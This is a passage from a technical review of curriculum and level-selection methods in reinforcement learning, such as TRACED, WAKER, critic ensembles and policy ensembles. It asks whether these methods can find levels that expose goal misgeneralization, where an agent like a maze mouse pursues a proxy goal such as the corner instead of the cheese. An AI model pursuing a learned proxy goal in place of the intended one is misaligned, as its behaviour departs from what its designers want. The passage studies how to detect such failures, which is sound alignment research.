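The disagreement may not be comparable in size between very different kinds of level. When Rigter and colleagues trained one model on both Clean Up and Terrain Walker, they had to standardise the estimates separately for each environment. That is easy when we know which levels belong together, but to standardise disambiguating levels separately, we would first have to identify them.

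Each run took six days on one GPU, compared with under two hours in the cheese mazes, and all 120 runs took about 720 GPU-days. Runs with random selection had the same six-day limit, so most of the computation goes into learning a world model from images, not choosing levels. The exploration policy uses the ensemble regardless of how levels are chosen.

### TRACED: adding prediction error to regret

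TRACED keeps the reward function and ACCEL's loop of replaying and editing levels, and changes only the level score. Cho and colleagues split regret at each step into three parts: the error in the estimated value of the current state, the difference in immediate reward between the best action and the one taken, and the difference in future value. They argue that positive value loss captures only the first part, and that errors in predicting transitions contribute to the third.

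A separate recurrent network therefore learns to predict what the agent will observe next. In Minigrid it predicts the next view of the maze, and in BipedalWalker the next 24 sensor readings. The score of a level is

score = positive value loss + c₁ · transition error + c₂ · co-learnability

where the transition error is an average over the episode. The weights c₁ and c₂, which the paper writes as α and β, are both 1 in Minigrid and 1.5 and 0.6 in BipedalWalker. TRACED ranks levels only after adding the terms, so their scales matter. Raising c₁ to 100 in Minigrid cut the share of test episodes solved from 0.70 to 0.07. DIPLR and CENIE avoid this problem by ranking each signal separately before mixing.

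The case for the transition term rests on the experiments, because the theory behind it has two weaknesses. First, the agent never plans with the transition model, so an error in that model need not be an error in the agent's behaviour. Second, Cho and colleagues present a theorem that the term, with the right weight, reduces the regret estimate's worst-case error, but their proof is flawed. It derives an upper bound on how much wrong transitions can distort predicted values, then treats that bound as the actual distortion. If the bound is 0.3 and the true distortion is zero, adding 0.3 makes the estimate worse.

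Co-learnability is meant to measure how much training on one level helps with others. After the agent trains on a level, TRACED averages the drop in estimated difficulty across the levels it replays next. A level's estimated difficulty is the sum of the first two terms of its score. For example, if the difficulties of the next three levels change from 0.50, 0.40 and 0.30 to 0.45, 0.30 and 0.33, the average drop is 0.04, so the earlier level's co-learnability is 0.04.

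This assigns credit only roughly. All the levels in a training batch get the same value, because the formula depends only on the levels replayed afterwards. The drop is also measured from each level's last visit, so it can include progress from other training in between. Cho and colleagues found that the measure persists to some extent. When they made a copy of the agent replay the same levels at the next step, the two values correlated at 0.40.

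### TRACED's results and ablations

Cho and colleagues compared the methods on twelve Minigrid mazes, with ten runs each, and on six BipedalWalker terrains, with five runs each.

| | Minigrid, share solved | Minigrid, training hours | BipedalWalker, mean return | BipedalWalker, training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACED, 10,000 updates | 0.66 | 13.8 | 90 | 35.6 |
| ACCEL, 10,000 updates | 0.54 | 12.9 | 50 | 33.3 |
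| ACCEL, 20,000 updates | 0.60 | 26.6 | 63 | 70.2 |
| PLR⊥, 20,000 updates | 0.65 | 31.8 | −2 | 71.0 |

For the same number of updates, TRACED used as many environment steps as ACCEL and took 6–7% longer. In the 51 × 51 maze from the CENIE experiments, it solved 27% of episodes after 10,000 updates, compared with 9% for ACCEL. Cho and colleagues did not report TRACED at 20,000 updates, because longer single runs of both methods fluctuated after reaching their peak. It isn't clear whether TRACED's final performance is higher or whether it only learns faster.

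Nearly half of TRACED's lead over ACCEL in the BipedalWalker average at 10,000 updates comes from the terrain with stumps, where TRACED's mean return was 34 with a standard error of 55.

Like CENIE, TRACED led to harder levels. After 10,000 updates, 14.6% of the levels in its BipedalWalker buffer met at least two of the thresholds for difficult terrain, while ACCEL's buffer had no such levels even after 20,000. In Minigrid, adding only the transition term to ACCEL made the mazes more complex almost as fast as the full method did, so the transition term seems to be the main reason the levels got harder.

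The ablations, which remove one part at a time, are less consistent about performance:

| Parts added to ACCEL | Minigrid, first comparison | Minigrid, second comparison | BipedalWalker, mean return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.49 | Not reported | 50 |
| Co-learnability only | 0.40 | 0.60 | 62 |
| Transition error only | 0.65 | 0.50 | 78 |
| Both | 0.70 | 0.70 | 90 |

In the first Minigrid comparison, the transition term accounts for most of the gain, and co-learnability alone hurts performance. In the second, which removes each part by setting its weight to zero, co-learnability ranks above the transition term. The BipedalWalker results agree with the first comparison, but their standard errors are 11 to 18 points. Using both parts worked best each time, and the evidence leans towards the transition term being more useful.

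Some of the transition error may be due to chance. The Minigrid agent sees only a small area in front of it, so even a well-trained model can't predict which walls will come into view next in a random maze. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the signal becomes noisy when transitions are highly random.

### Why reward-free coverage might help

WAKER's objective covers all reward functions, including those for reaching the cheese and for reaching the corner. A world model with low error everywhere would let a policy learn to reach the cheese wherever it is, including on squares that a mouse that runs to the corner never visits. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention world models as one way to train an agent on disambiguating levels once someone has identified those levels.

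WAKER also has an advantage in scoring levels because a proxy goal can't narrow the route of its exploration policy, which gets no reward for reaching the corner or the cheese. DIPLR, CENIE and TRACED all score levels using the path of the agent's current policy, so a mouse that always runs to the corner reveals little about the rest of the maze.

Scoring levels by model error could also identify disambiguating levels that contain unusual events, though nobody has tried this. In Keys and Chests, the mouse can pick up a fourth key only on the disambiguating levels. A model that predicts how many keys the mouse is carrying would have trained on few examples with a fourth key, and might therefore err on the levels that the sampled regret estimate ranked too low.

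Clean Up shows how such a link can arise by accident. One task is to sort blocks by colour, and another is to push all blocks to the blue area. If every block is blue, the two tasks are the same, but a single green block makes them different. If sorting is the intended goal and pushing everything to blue is the proxy, the random generator's rules imply that the base rate α of disambiguating levels is about 0.33 overall and 0.8 among levels with four blocks. WAKER favoured large arenas with many blocks, so it probably raised the share of disambiguating levels, though through the number of blocks and not their colour. Rigter and colleagues taught the two tasks separately, with the correct reward for each, so their results don't show whether raising that share would prevent goal misgeneralization.

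### Why accurate predictions can leave a proxy goal in place

Abdel Sadek and colleagues define an environment's levels and transitions separately from its reward function, so two goals can share the same environment. Prediction error depends only on the transitions. If a world model has learned exactly how the mouse moves, how walls block it and what happens at the cheese, its error is zero on every level. WAKER therefore gives a high-regret level, where the mouse runs to the corner and ignores the cheese, the same score as a level with the cheese in the corner.

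A real model would make some errors, and at first it might make more when the cheese is in an unusual place. But it may need only a few examples to learn that the cheese doesn't move, wherever it is placed, while the mouse may need far more practice to stop running to the corner. The model's error could therefore fall long before the mouse's goal changes, even though true regret stays high for as long as the mouse ignores the cheese.

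This doesn't contradict WAKER's bound, which applies to a policy that is optimal inside the model for the correct reward function. In practice, Rigter and colleagues label the stored data with rewards, train a network to predict those rewards, and then train the policy on the network's predictions. If the cheese was in the corner on nearly every stored level, the network could get nearly every label right by predicting reward for the corner. The policy would then learn the proxy goal in the second stage, no matter how accurately the model predicted transitions. More data from disambiguating levels would help, but WAKER collects more only if the model's error is high on those levels.

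TRACED does include reward, through positive value loss. But this loss can be low for a mouse that runs to the corner, and the transition error adds little to the score if the world model has learned what happens along the route.

One possible remedy is to score errors in predicted reward as well. *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) adds a reward-prediction loss to ensemble disagreement and chooses the environment with the highest total. In the cheese maze, a model that predicts reward in the corner would have a large loss when none arrives, whereas positive value loss would ignore this shortfall. Replacing the paper's curriculum with a random order hurt performance more on new tasks than on single-task learning. Feng and colleagues did not test the reward term separately from the rest of the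 curriculum, and their robot tasks had no proxy goal.

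## Value disagreement sampling: ensembles of critics

Value disagreement sampling trains several critics to predict returns, rather than the next state as WAKER's ensemble does, and favours the tasks on which the critics' predictions differ most. *Automatic Curriculum Learning through Value Disagreement* (Zhang, Abbeel and Pinto, 2020) introduced the method for agents that have to reach many different targets, and it sped up learning on most of the tasks in the paper. Nobody seems to have used it to rank levels in prioritized replay. It may also be a poor way to find levels that expose a proxy goal, because critics trained on the same rewards can share the same error, so their predictions agree.

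### How the method picks goals

In this line of work, a goal is an instruction that the agent receives as part of its input, such as a position for a robot's gripper to reach. The agent doesn't have to infer it from reward, as the mouse does with the cheese. The reward is −1 on each step when the agent is away from the goal and 0 when it is close enough. A single policy learns to follow all the instructions, and the method decides which ones it should practise:

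1. Draw a set of candidate goals uniformly from all possible goals.
2. For each candidate g, have each critic predict the return from the start of the episode, and compute the standard deviation σ(g) of these predictions.
3. Pick a goal with probability f(σ(g)) / Σ f(σ(g′)), where the sum runs over the candidates.
4. Run the policy with that goal and store the experience.
5. Update each critic on its own random batches of stored experience, and update the policy in the usual way.

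Zhang and colleagues used three critics, each starting from different random weights, and set f(σ) = σ, so a goal with twice the spread in value estimates is twice as likely to be sampled. These critics are separate from the one that trains the policy, so the method works with any algorithm for goal-conditioned agents.

Suppose an episode lasts 50 steps and three critics make these invented predictions, ignoring discounting:

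| Goal | Predicted returns | Spread σ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | −9, −10, −11 | 0.82 | 8.3% |
| Frontier | −20, −30, −40 | 8.2 | 83.3% |
| Out of reach | −48, −49, −50 | 0.82 | 8.3% |

The agent always reaches the mastered goal, so all three critics have trained on many similar returns and converged to about −10. It never reaches the third goal, so the returns there are also similar, and the critics have converged to about −50. It reaches the frontier goal only occasionally, when a random move helps. Each critic has trained on a different sample of these successes and failures, so their predictions still differ widely.

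The critics' estimates for unreachable goals have a low spread only after the critics have learned from failures. At the start of training, their random weights make them disagree about all goals, so the method picks goals almost uniformly. In the mazes that Zhang and colleagues plotted, the area of high spread moved away from the starting point as the agent improved.

### Eighteen tasks with sparse rewards

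| Tasks | Number | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arm that reaches, pushes, slides or lifts | 4 | Uniform goals, RIAC, Covar-GMM, ALP-GMM |
| Robot hand that moves its fingertips or turns a block, egg or pen | 9 | The same four |
| Two-dimensional mazes | 3 | The same four |
| Simulated four-legged "ant" that navigates | 2 | Uniform goals, GoalGAN |

RIAC and ALP-GMM tend to choose goals on which the agent's performance is changing quickly, and Covar-GMM tends to choose goals where reward varies together with training time. GoalGAN trains a network to generate goals of intermediate difficulty. The uniform baseline picks goals at random. Like value disagreement sampling, it uses hindsight experience replay, which also stores a copy of each episode with the goal replaced by a state the agent reached.

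Zhang and colleagues report the gains as learning curves over five runs and give no summary number. Their method learned in fewer steps than the baselines on most of the first 16 tasks, although uniform sampling was competitive on some. The comparison with uniform sampling is the fairest because both used the same learning algorithm and settings. The RIAC and GMM baselines used a different algorithm, which could account for part of the gap. On the ant tasks, value disagreement sampling beat GoalGAN, but so did uniform sampling.

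The method was not sensitive to its settings. Ten critics did no better than three in the maze test. Replacing σ with its square, exponential or hyperbolic tangent also made little difference, which is surprising because these functions can change the probabilities a lot. In the example above, the frontier goal's probability would be 98% with the square and 43% with the hyperbolic tangent. Perhaps the agent learns quickly as long as it practises frontier goals reasonably often. The method also helped without hindsight replay, but the two worked best together.

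These results measure learning speed. The agent is told its goal in both training and testing, so none of the 18 tasks can show whether the method prevents goal misgeneralization.

### Later methods built on critic ensembles

In *Query The Agent*, Alverio, Katz and Barbu (2022) object that the extra critics measure their own uncertainty, which can come to differ from the agent's. They also object to drawing candidates from the whole space, including places the agent has never seen. Their method, QTA, draws candidates from states the agent has already visited and uses its three critics both to train the policy and to score goals. Each critic has a small additional output layer that predicts the next state from the critic's internal features, and QTA scores a goal by how much these predictions differ.

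Alverio and colleagues compared the methods in mazes of increasing length, with 12 runs per maze. Value disagreement sampling was competitive in the shortest mazes but failed to solve many of the longer ones. QTA did much worse when they changed it to use the spread of predicted returns. They attribute this to the spread of predicted returns being noisier than the spread of next-state predictions, because a predicted return combines errors about the reward, the next state and the value of that state.

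QTA seems much more sensitive to errors in its score than the original method. Adding noise with a standard deviation of between 0.01 and 0.05 harmed its performance and eventually made it collapse. This may be due to the selection rule more than the score. Alverio and colleagues scale uncertainty to lie between 0 and 1, and with their published settings QTA can only select goals whose uncertainty is above about 0.944. If they added the noise after scaling, a standard deviation of 0.05 is nearly the width of that range. Prioritized replay with a sharp temperature would be similarly sensitive to a noisy signal.

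*Variational Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Unsupervised Discovery of Skills* (Kim, Lee and Choi, 2023) combines disagreement with novelty. The agent learns to reach as many states as possible without a task reward. It picks each goal state with probability proportional to the variance of three critics' predictions multiplied by a negative power of how often it has visited that state. With a power of −1, used for the mazes and robot-arm tasks, a state visited a quarter as often as another is four times as likely to be picked if the variance is the same.

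This method outperformed the baselines in all ten simulated environments. One baseline, Skew-Fit, uses the same visit term without the variance, so the improvement over it suggests that disagreement helps beyond novelty alone. Kim and colleagues did not compare their method with value disagreement sampling. They confirmed that the variance was low for goals the agent reached easily or could barely reach, and higher for those in between. They suspect that training sometimes diverged on a lifting task because the variance stayed high in a small region and the agent kept practising there.

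A more recent method, from Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), in *DISCOVER*, is for agents with one difficult final goal g*. It uses six critics to choose intermediate goals among the states the agent has already reached. As implemented, the score simplifies to

score(g) = a · V(s₀, g) + (1 − a) · V(g, g*) + σ(s₀, g)

Here V is the critics' average prediction, σ is their spread, and s₀ is the starting state. The first term favours goals the agent can reach, and the second favours goals from which it could reach g*. The weight a adjusts so that the agent reaches about half of its chosen goals.

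The second term made a large difference in mazes with up to six dimensions. A version that used only reachability and spread failed above three dimensions, while the full method solved every maze. Disagreement finds tasks at the edge of the agent's ability, but many of those tasks may be irrelevant to the one that matters. In level selection, an example would be a winding maze with the cheese in the corner.

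### Ranking levels by critic disagreement

No published method appears to use the spread of a critic ensemble to rank levels in prioritized replay. The original method by Jiang and colleagues uses the errors of a single critic. Among recent systems, *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* ranks levels by learnability, which is highest when the agent succeeds half the time. *Avalon-M1* (2026) trains without a critic and scores a task by comparing the rewards of several attempts. The score is zero if all the attempts earn the same reward, so disambiguating levels would score zero under this method too for a mouse that always runs to the corner.

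The closest uses of ensembles in replay choose individual steps of stored experience, not levels. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) separates disagreement within an ensemble, which more training can reduce, from irreducible randomness in the returns. Alverio and colleagues also tried replaying steps more often when their QTA uncertainty was high. This helped in longer mazes, while the standard approach of prioritizing steps with high temporal-difference errors did not.

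The method would be simple to adapt to levels. Each critic would predict the return from a level's starting state, and the spread of their predictions would give a second ranking to mix with regret. The level generator would supply the candidates, so the objection about access to unseen states would not apply. In the cheese mazes, the agent observes the whole grid, so the critics could score a new level without running the policy on it. This could take far less computation than an episode of up to 128 steps, which would help when disambiguating levels are rare. In Minigrid, the first observation shows only a small area, so the critics would need a full trajectory.

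### How critics can agree on a proxy goal

The spread measures only the part of the critics' error that they don't share. If σ is the standard deviation of their predictions Vᵢ, then

average of (Vᵢ − actual return)² = (average Vᵢ − actual return)² + σ²

Suppose the cheese was in the corner on nearly every training level, and all three critics have learned that reaching the corner is worth about 0.98. Their predictions might then look like this (the numbers are again invented):

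| Level | Predictions | Spread σ | Actual return | True regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner, simple maze | 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.008 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Cheese elsewhere, mouse runs to the corner | 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 | 0.008 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Cheese in the corner, winding maze | 0.20, 0.50, 0.80 | 0.245 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

On the second level, σ² makes up less than 0.01% of the critics' squared error. That level scores the same as the simple maze with the cheese in the corner, and the winding maze ranks above both.

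Training on disambiguating levels could correct the critics' mistake, but their predictions might soon agree again. If the mouse still runs to the corner, the return is 0 every time, and eventually all the critics predict about 0. The level then resembles the earlier example's level with an out-of-reach goal, even though its true regret is still 0.99. The spread is high only between these two periods of agreement, while some critics have learned to predict failure and others haven't.

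PLR⊥ makes even this less likely, because it doesn't train on levels it has only evaluated. If a disambiguating level is never replayed, the critics never learn from the mouse's failure there. Separate scoring critics could train on the evaluation runs without changing the policy, but nobody seems to have tried this.

There is some evidence that a critic can learn a proxy. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* found that the critic in CoinRun assigned high value to the end of the level, where the coin had always been in training, instead of to the coin. The policy had learned something different. It moved as far right as possible, even past a wall at the end of the level, while the critic's predictions were highest just before the agent passed the wall. A critic's errors therefore don't directly measure what the policy pursues. The experiment didn't test whether several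 critics would learn the same proxy.

If one critic learned to value the corner and another the cheese, the spread would be high on exactly the levels that distinguish the two goals. Different starting weights may not be enough to make the critics diverge in this way. *Diversify & Conquer* (Cho, Lee and Kim, 2023) trains classifiers to distinguish states the agent has visited from examples of success, and adds a loss term that pushes their predictions to be independent on states drawn from the whole space. A similar term could push critics to disagree about disambiguating levels, provided the generator produces some, but the critics might also disagree about details unrelated to either goal.

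Critic disagreement depends more on reward than the signals in DIPLR and CENIE do, because every critic learns from the same rewards as the policy. When positive value loss is low because the critic has learned the corner's value, disagreement is likely to be low for the same reason.

### The cost of extra critics

Extra critics learn from experience the agent has already collected, so they need more network updates but no more steps in the environment. A full extra policy also has to act in the environment, so training three policies for 200 million steps each takes 600 million steps, while training one policy with three extra critics takes 200 million. In tests, three critics matched larger ensembles, which suggests that a small ensemble is enough to find frontier goals, though it may be too small to include a critic that has learned a different goal from the rest.

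No study seems to compare the compute requirements of the two directly. *minimax* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) gives a rough indication of how much time extra policies add, by timing PAIRED, which trains two agents and a level generator. In older code, a maze run took 426 hours with PAIRED and 119 hours with PLR⊥. In the paper's faster code, which runs the agents in parallel, the times were 7 and 5 hours. These figures overstate the time a second policy adds, because they include training the generator, and they show that the added time depends heavily on the implementation.

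Critics can also require a lot of compute if the networks are large. Diaz-Bone and colleagues note that the compute needed to train an ensemble could limit their method in language tasks, where a single critic may be a very large model. Systems like *Avalon-M1*, which have no critic, would have to add the whole ensemble just to score tasks.

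## Ensembles of policies and the goals they learn

Disagreement between policies may be a better sign of a disambiguating level than disagreement between critics, because policies that pursue different goals have to act differently when the goals conflict. If some policies in an ensemble go to the corner and others go to the cheese, they would behave much alike when the cheese is in the corner and differently when it is elsewhere. Such an ensemble is hard to get because policies trained in the same way often learn the same goal, and they then agree even on the levels that would expose it.

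No published method seems to rank levels by how much the policies in an ensemble disagree. A few methods compare policies for other purposes, and some experiments show how much learned goals vary between training runs.

### Measuring disagreement between policies

A simple score compares each policy's action probabilities with the ensemble's average:

disagreement(θ) = (1/T) · Σₜ (1/k) · Σᵢ KL( πᵢ(sₜ) ‖ π̄(sₜ) )

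Here k is the number of policies, πᵢ(sₜ) is policy i's action distribution in state sₜ, and π̄(sₜ) is the ensemble's average distribution. The score is zero if all the policies have the same distribution. With two policies, it can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69.

Suppose the corner is above the mouse and the cheese is to the mouse's right. One policy moves up with probability 0.91 and the other moves right with probability 0.91, and each gives 0.03 to every other move. The disagreement at that step is 0.52. If both policies moved up with probability 0.91, it would be zero.

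The states can come from the main agent's own trajectory, so the other members don't have to play the level. A mouse that runs to the corner spends most of a disambiguating level sitting there, while a policy that seeks the cheese would leave at once. The two would therefore disagree at nearly every step.

Policies can also disagree for reasons unrelated to their goals. In an open room there are many equally short routes to the corner, and two policies that both go there may take different ones. In a winding maze, they may get lost in different places. Comparing where the policies end up, or what return they get, would avoid the problem of equally short routes, but then every member of the ensemble has to play the level.

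### Uncertainty in a single policy

It would be cheaper to use the uncertainty of one policy. The entropy of a policy's action probabilities is low when it strongly prefers one action and high when it is undecided. For an ensemble,

entropy of the average policy = average entropy of the members + disagreement

In the example above, this is 0.92 = 0.40 + 0.52. A single policy's entropy measures only the 0.40 term, which is the same whether or not the cheese is in the corner, because a mouse that has firmly learned the wrong goal is not uncertain about where to go.

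The original *Prioritized Level Replay* paper tested three scores of this kind: the policy's entropy, the gap in probability between its two most likely actions, and one minus the probability of the most likely action. Jiang and colleagues trained agents on 200 levels of each of the 16 Procgen games, a set of arcade-style games with randomly generated levels, and tested them on new levels.

The uncertainty scores gave inconsistent results. For example, several of the alternative scores helped in BigFish, but in Ninja they made no difference or hurt performance. The absolute-value score based on the critic's errors was more reliable and led to significantly higher test returns in 10 of the 16 games. These results concern general performance, since the training and test levels did not put a proxy goal in conflict with the intended one.

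*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports a later CoinRun experiment in which a misgeneralizing agent's uncertainty about its actions rose mostly at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin.

### LEEP: policies trained on different levels

LEEP trains the kind of ensemble that level selection would need, but uses disagreement for the opposite purpose. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) designed it in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* for agents with a limited set of training levels, which leaves the agent unsure what will work on new ones. One of their examples is a game in which the agent guesses the label of a picture until it gets it right. A standard agent that guesses wrong on a new picture repeats the same guess at every step instead of moving on to its second choice.

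LEEP trains four policies, each on its own sample of the training levels, drawn with replacement. It penalizes each policy for diverging from a combined policy. To form the combined policy, LEEP takes the highest probability that any policy gives each action and rescales these probabilities to add up to 1. For the two mice in the example, the combined policy would move up or right with probability 0.48 each, and each mouse's penalty would be 0.53. Averaged over a level, this penalty could serve as a disagreement signal, but LEEP uses it only to make the policies more similar and picks training levels uniformly.

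Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP on four Procgen games with 200 training levels each. On new levels, it outperformed PPO, a standard training algorithm, in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and matched it in BigFish. With only 50 training levels in Maze, PPO's test return fell during training to below that of the untrained policy, but LEEP avoided this drop. An ensemble without the penalty did better than a single policy but worse than LEEP. Encouraging agreement therefore seems to help performance on new levels, but the same penalty would tend to erase the differences between policies that reveal a disambiguating level.

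Training the members on different samples could still help them learn different goals. Each sample leaves out about 37% of the levels. If one of the 200 levels is disambiguating, there is an 82% chance that some of the four policies train on it and others don't, but one level may be too little to change a policy's goal. The approach would also need adapting to settings like the cheese mazes, where the generator supplies new levels throughout training.

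### READ-C: comparing a policy with a teacher or its past self

READ-C uses the divergence between policies to design a curriculum, but it selects starting states within one task rather than different levels. *Autonomous Curriculum Design via Relative Entropy Based Task Modifications* (Satici, Wang and Roberts, 2025) tests two versions. The first compares the agent with a teacher that has already learned the task, then starts the next round of training from the visited state where they differ most. If the teacher had learned the intended goal, this would find the states where pursuing a proxy makes the agent act wrongly, but anyone who had such a teacher could use it instead of the agent.

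The second version compares the agent with an earlier copy of itself. A regression model, trained on a simpler version of the task, uses this comparison and other data about the agent's decisions to predict how far the agent is from the best policy. This comparison has the same weakness as DivSP's comparison of Alice and Bob, because a mouse that keeps running to the corner behaves the same as its earlier copy.

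One variant of the second version had the lowest average training time of the methods tested in a 20 × 20 grid where the agent has to fetch a key and open a lock. It also learned faster than a method that picks the tasks that change the policy most, although the confidence intervals overlapped. The overlap shrank when Satici and colleagues counted the 245,000 steps that the other method uses to choose tasks. They counted no such overhead for READ-C, even though it needs a trained teacher or a trained regression model.

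### Enhanced POET: how a population ranks on each level

*Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) selects levels while training a population of agents, each paired with its own level. It regularly creates new levels by altering existing ones. Wang and colleagues argue that a level poses a new kind of challenge if it changes which agents do best. For example, a robot that walks with one leg raised wastes energy and ranks last on flat ground, but it may rank first on terrain with tall stumps because its gait lets it step over them.

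To compute a new level's novelty, the algorithm:

1. Runs every agent on the level, including the agents it has retired to an archive.
2. Limits the returns to a set range, so that all clear failures count as equal, and so do all clear successes.
3. Replaces the returns with ranks, scaled to run from −0.5 to 0.5.
4. Averages the distance between this list of ranks and those of the five most similar levels.

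In a population of five mice, suppose three run to the corner and two go to the cheese. When the cheese is in the corner, all five succeed. If tied mice share an average rank, their scaled ranks are then all zero. When the cheese is elsewhere, the two cheese-seekers tie at 0.375 and the other three tie at −0.25. The distance between these two levels is 0.68. A second level where all five reach the cheese in the corner would be at a distance of zero from the first, however different its walls were.

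If all five mice run to the corner, they tie on the disambiguating level too, so it no longer counts as novel. Enhanced POET would probably reject the level even earlier, because it discards new levels that are too hard for all the existing agents. But Enhanced POET's agents may have more varied goals than an ensemble whose members all train on the same levels, since each agent trains mainly on its own level.

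Wang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated two-legged robot. With the ranking score, they produced levels as varied and difficult as those from a novelty measure designed by hand for that environment, but this required 82% more computation. The experiment shows that the score can be used to find new physical challenges. It included no proxy goal, so it doesn't show whether the score can be used to distinguish goals.

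### The chance that an ensemble contains both goals

Reward doesn't make the ensemble members' goals differ. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives the example of an agent trained to predict whether code is correct. If the engineers who label the code never make a mistake in training, predicting the truth and predicting what the engineers would say are both optimal. Training could produce either goal, but an ensemble is useful only if training produces each of them reasonably often.

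Suppose each policy learns the intended goal with probability p, independently of the others, and otherwise learns the proxy. An ensemble of k policies contains both goals with probability

1 − pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ

The table shows the results for p = 0.05. The last column gives the disagreement at one step if exactly one member heads for the cheese and the rest head for the corner, with the same action probabilities as before.

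| Members | Chance of both goals | Disagreement with one cheese-seeker |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| 20 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 59 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

A larger ensemble is more likely to include policies that pursue each goal, but a lone cheese-seeker has less effect on the average disagreement. With twenty members, a winding maze where several policies get lost could easily score higher than a level that distinguishes the two goals. Using the largest disagreement between any two members would solve this, but then a single badly trained policy could determine the ranking.

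The members also share an architecture, a training algorithm and a reward function, so their goals probably aren't independent. Suppose that in nine set-ups out of ten every policy learns the proxy, and in the tenth each policy has an even chance of learning either goal. The average p is still 0.05, but the chance that an ensemble contains both goals is now 0.09 with five members and 0.10 with twenty, so adding members hardly helps.

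### How much learned goals vary

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that agents misgeneralized in the same way across several random seeds in each of its environments, including CoinRun and a maze with the cheese always in one corner. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. The agreement across seeds suggests that p can be very low when training contains no disambiguating levels, though a handful of runs can't rule out rare exceptions.

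Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in simplified 5 × 5 mazes. In the first experiments, 100 agents that differed only in their seed learned to reach a yellow line. The researchers then gave the agents a choice between two new objects on 1,000 test levels.

| Choice | Background | What the agents preferred |
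|---|---|---|
| Red line or yellow gem | Textured | Most strongly preferred the gem, and several had no preference |
| Green line or yellow gem | Textured | Many preferred the line, others the gem |
| Red line or green line | Black | Roughly even split, with many having no strong preference |

Most agents still navigated well in the tests with textured backgrounds, so the differences between them mainly reflect the goals they had learned. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trace much of the variation to colour channels. On a screen, yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either channel. An agent that relies on the green channel can also find a green line, but not a red one. An agent's preference between red and green lines explained 56% of the variation in its choice between the red line and the gem, so colour channels account for only part of the pattern.

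The table suggests that an ensemble's usefulness depends on which levels the generator produces. The first two rows show results for the same 100 agents. They mostly agreed when choosing between a red line and a yellow gem, so they would have given such levels a low disagreement score, but they disagreed when the line was green.

Goals would probably vary less in a setting like the cheese mazes, for two reasons. First, red and green are about equally useful for finding a yellow line on a black background, so chance can decide between them, whereas the corner may be much easier to learn than the cheese, in which case most seeds would lead to the same goal. Second, the seed in these experiments changed the training levels as well as the network's initial weights, and policies that train on identical levels would probably vary less.

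Some preferences were very rare. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also trained 512 agents to reach a white line, and only one of the capable agents strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If a goal appears in one run out of 512, an ensemble of twenty has about a 4% chance of including it, and an ensemble would need about 355 members to have an even chance.

Varying how ensemble members train may work better than varying the seed. Brown and Young used only one seed for each training history in their study of goal generalisation, so they didn't measure variation between seeds directly. But their model, with 57 fitted parameters shared across 298 agents, predicted the agents' preferences from their training histories fairly well, and it also worked for histories it had not been fitted to. If the seed had mattered more than the history, these predictions should have failed.

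Swapping the order of two training targets sometimes changed an agent's final preferences considerably. Across all the agents, however, a version of the model that ignored the order did nearly as well, so what the agents trained on mattered more than the order. Varying what the ensemble's members train on is a problem for level selection because it may require the disambiguating levels that the ensemble is supposed to find. Varying what the members observe is more practical. In one of the cheese mazes, agents became much more likely to pursue the dish when Abdel Sadek and colleagues marked it in more of the input grids, so an ensemble could include policies with different numbers of grids that mark the dish.

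### Training policies to disagree

Another option is to encourage the members to differ during training. Researchers have developed this idea mostly for classifiers. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) trains one classifier in the usual way, then trains a second to minimise

error on the training data + c · agreement with the first classifier on new data

where c sets the strength of the second term. The new data needs no labels, but it has to come from a different distribution from the training data, so that two classifiers can both fit the training data and still disagree. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) proposes a method that doesn't need this separate dataset.

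Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, train a set of classifiers that fit the training data but disagree on new inputs, then choose one using a small amount of extra information, such as a few labels. This improved performance on image and text benchmarks when the test data differed from the training data.

In reinforcement learning, the level generator could supply the new data, and the reward could resolve disagreements between policies. If one policy goes to the corner and another to the cheese, running each for one episode shows which goal earns the reward. The pressure to disagree could also produce irrelevant differences. At a base rate of 0.001, the cheese is in the corner on 999 out of 1,000 new levels, and the easiest way for two policies to differ on those levels without losing reward is to take different routes to the corner.

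*CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reports the nearest test with a proxy goal. Its agent, ACE, learned from levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then saw levels with the coin elsewhere but received no reward information there. It compared the new levels with the old ones to form two hypotheses about the reward, and one extra bit of information told it which to follow. ACE went back for the coin in a situation where a standard agent stayed stuck. This is evidence that unlabelled levels can help separate an intended goal from a proxy. But ACE compared reward functions instead of policies, and it did not have to find the new levels because the researchers supplied them.

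Forcing members to disagree can also make them worse at the task. In experiments with image classifiers, *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (2023) found that ensembles with more disagreement had lower average accuracy. In a maze, worse policies would get lost more often, which would add to the irrelevant disagreement. Training the main agent separately and using the ensemble only to score levels could protect the main agent from this.

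### The cost of extra policies

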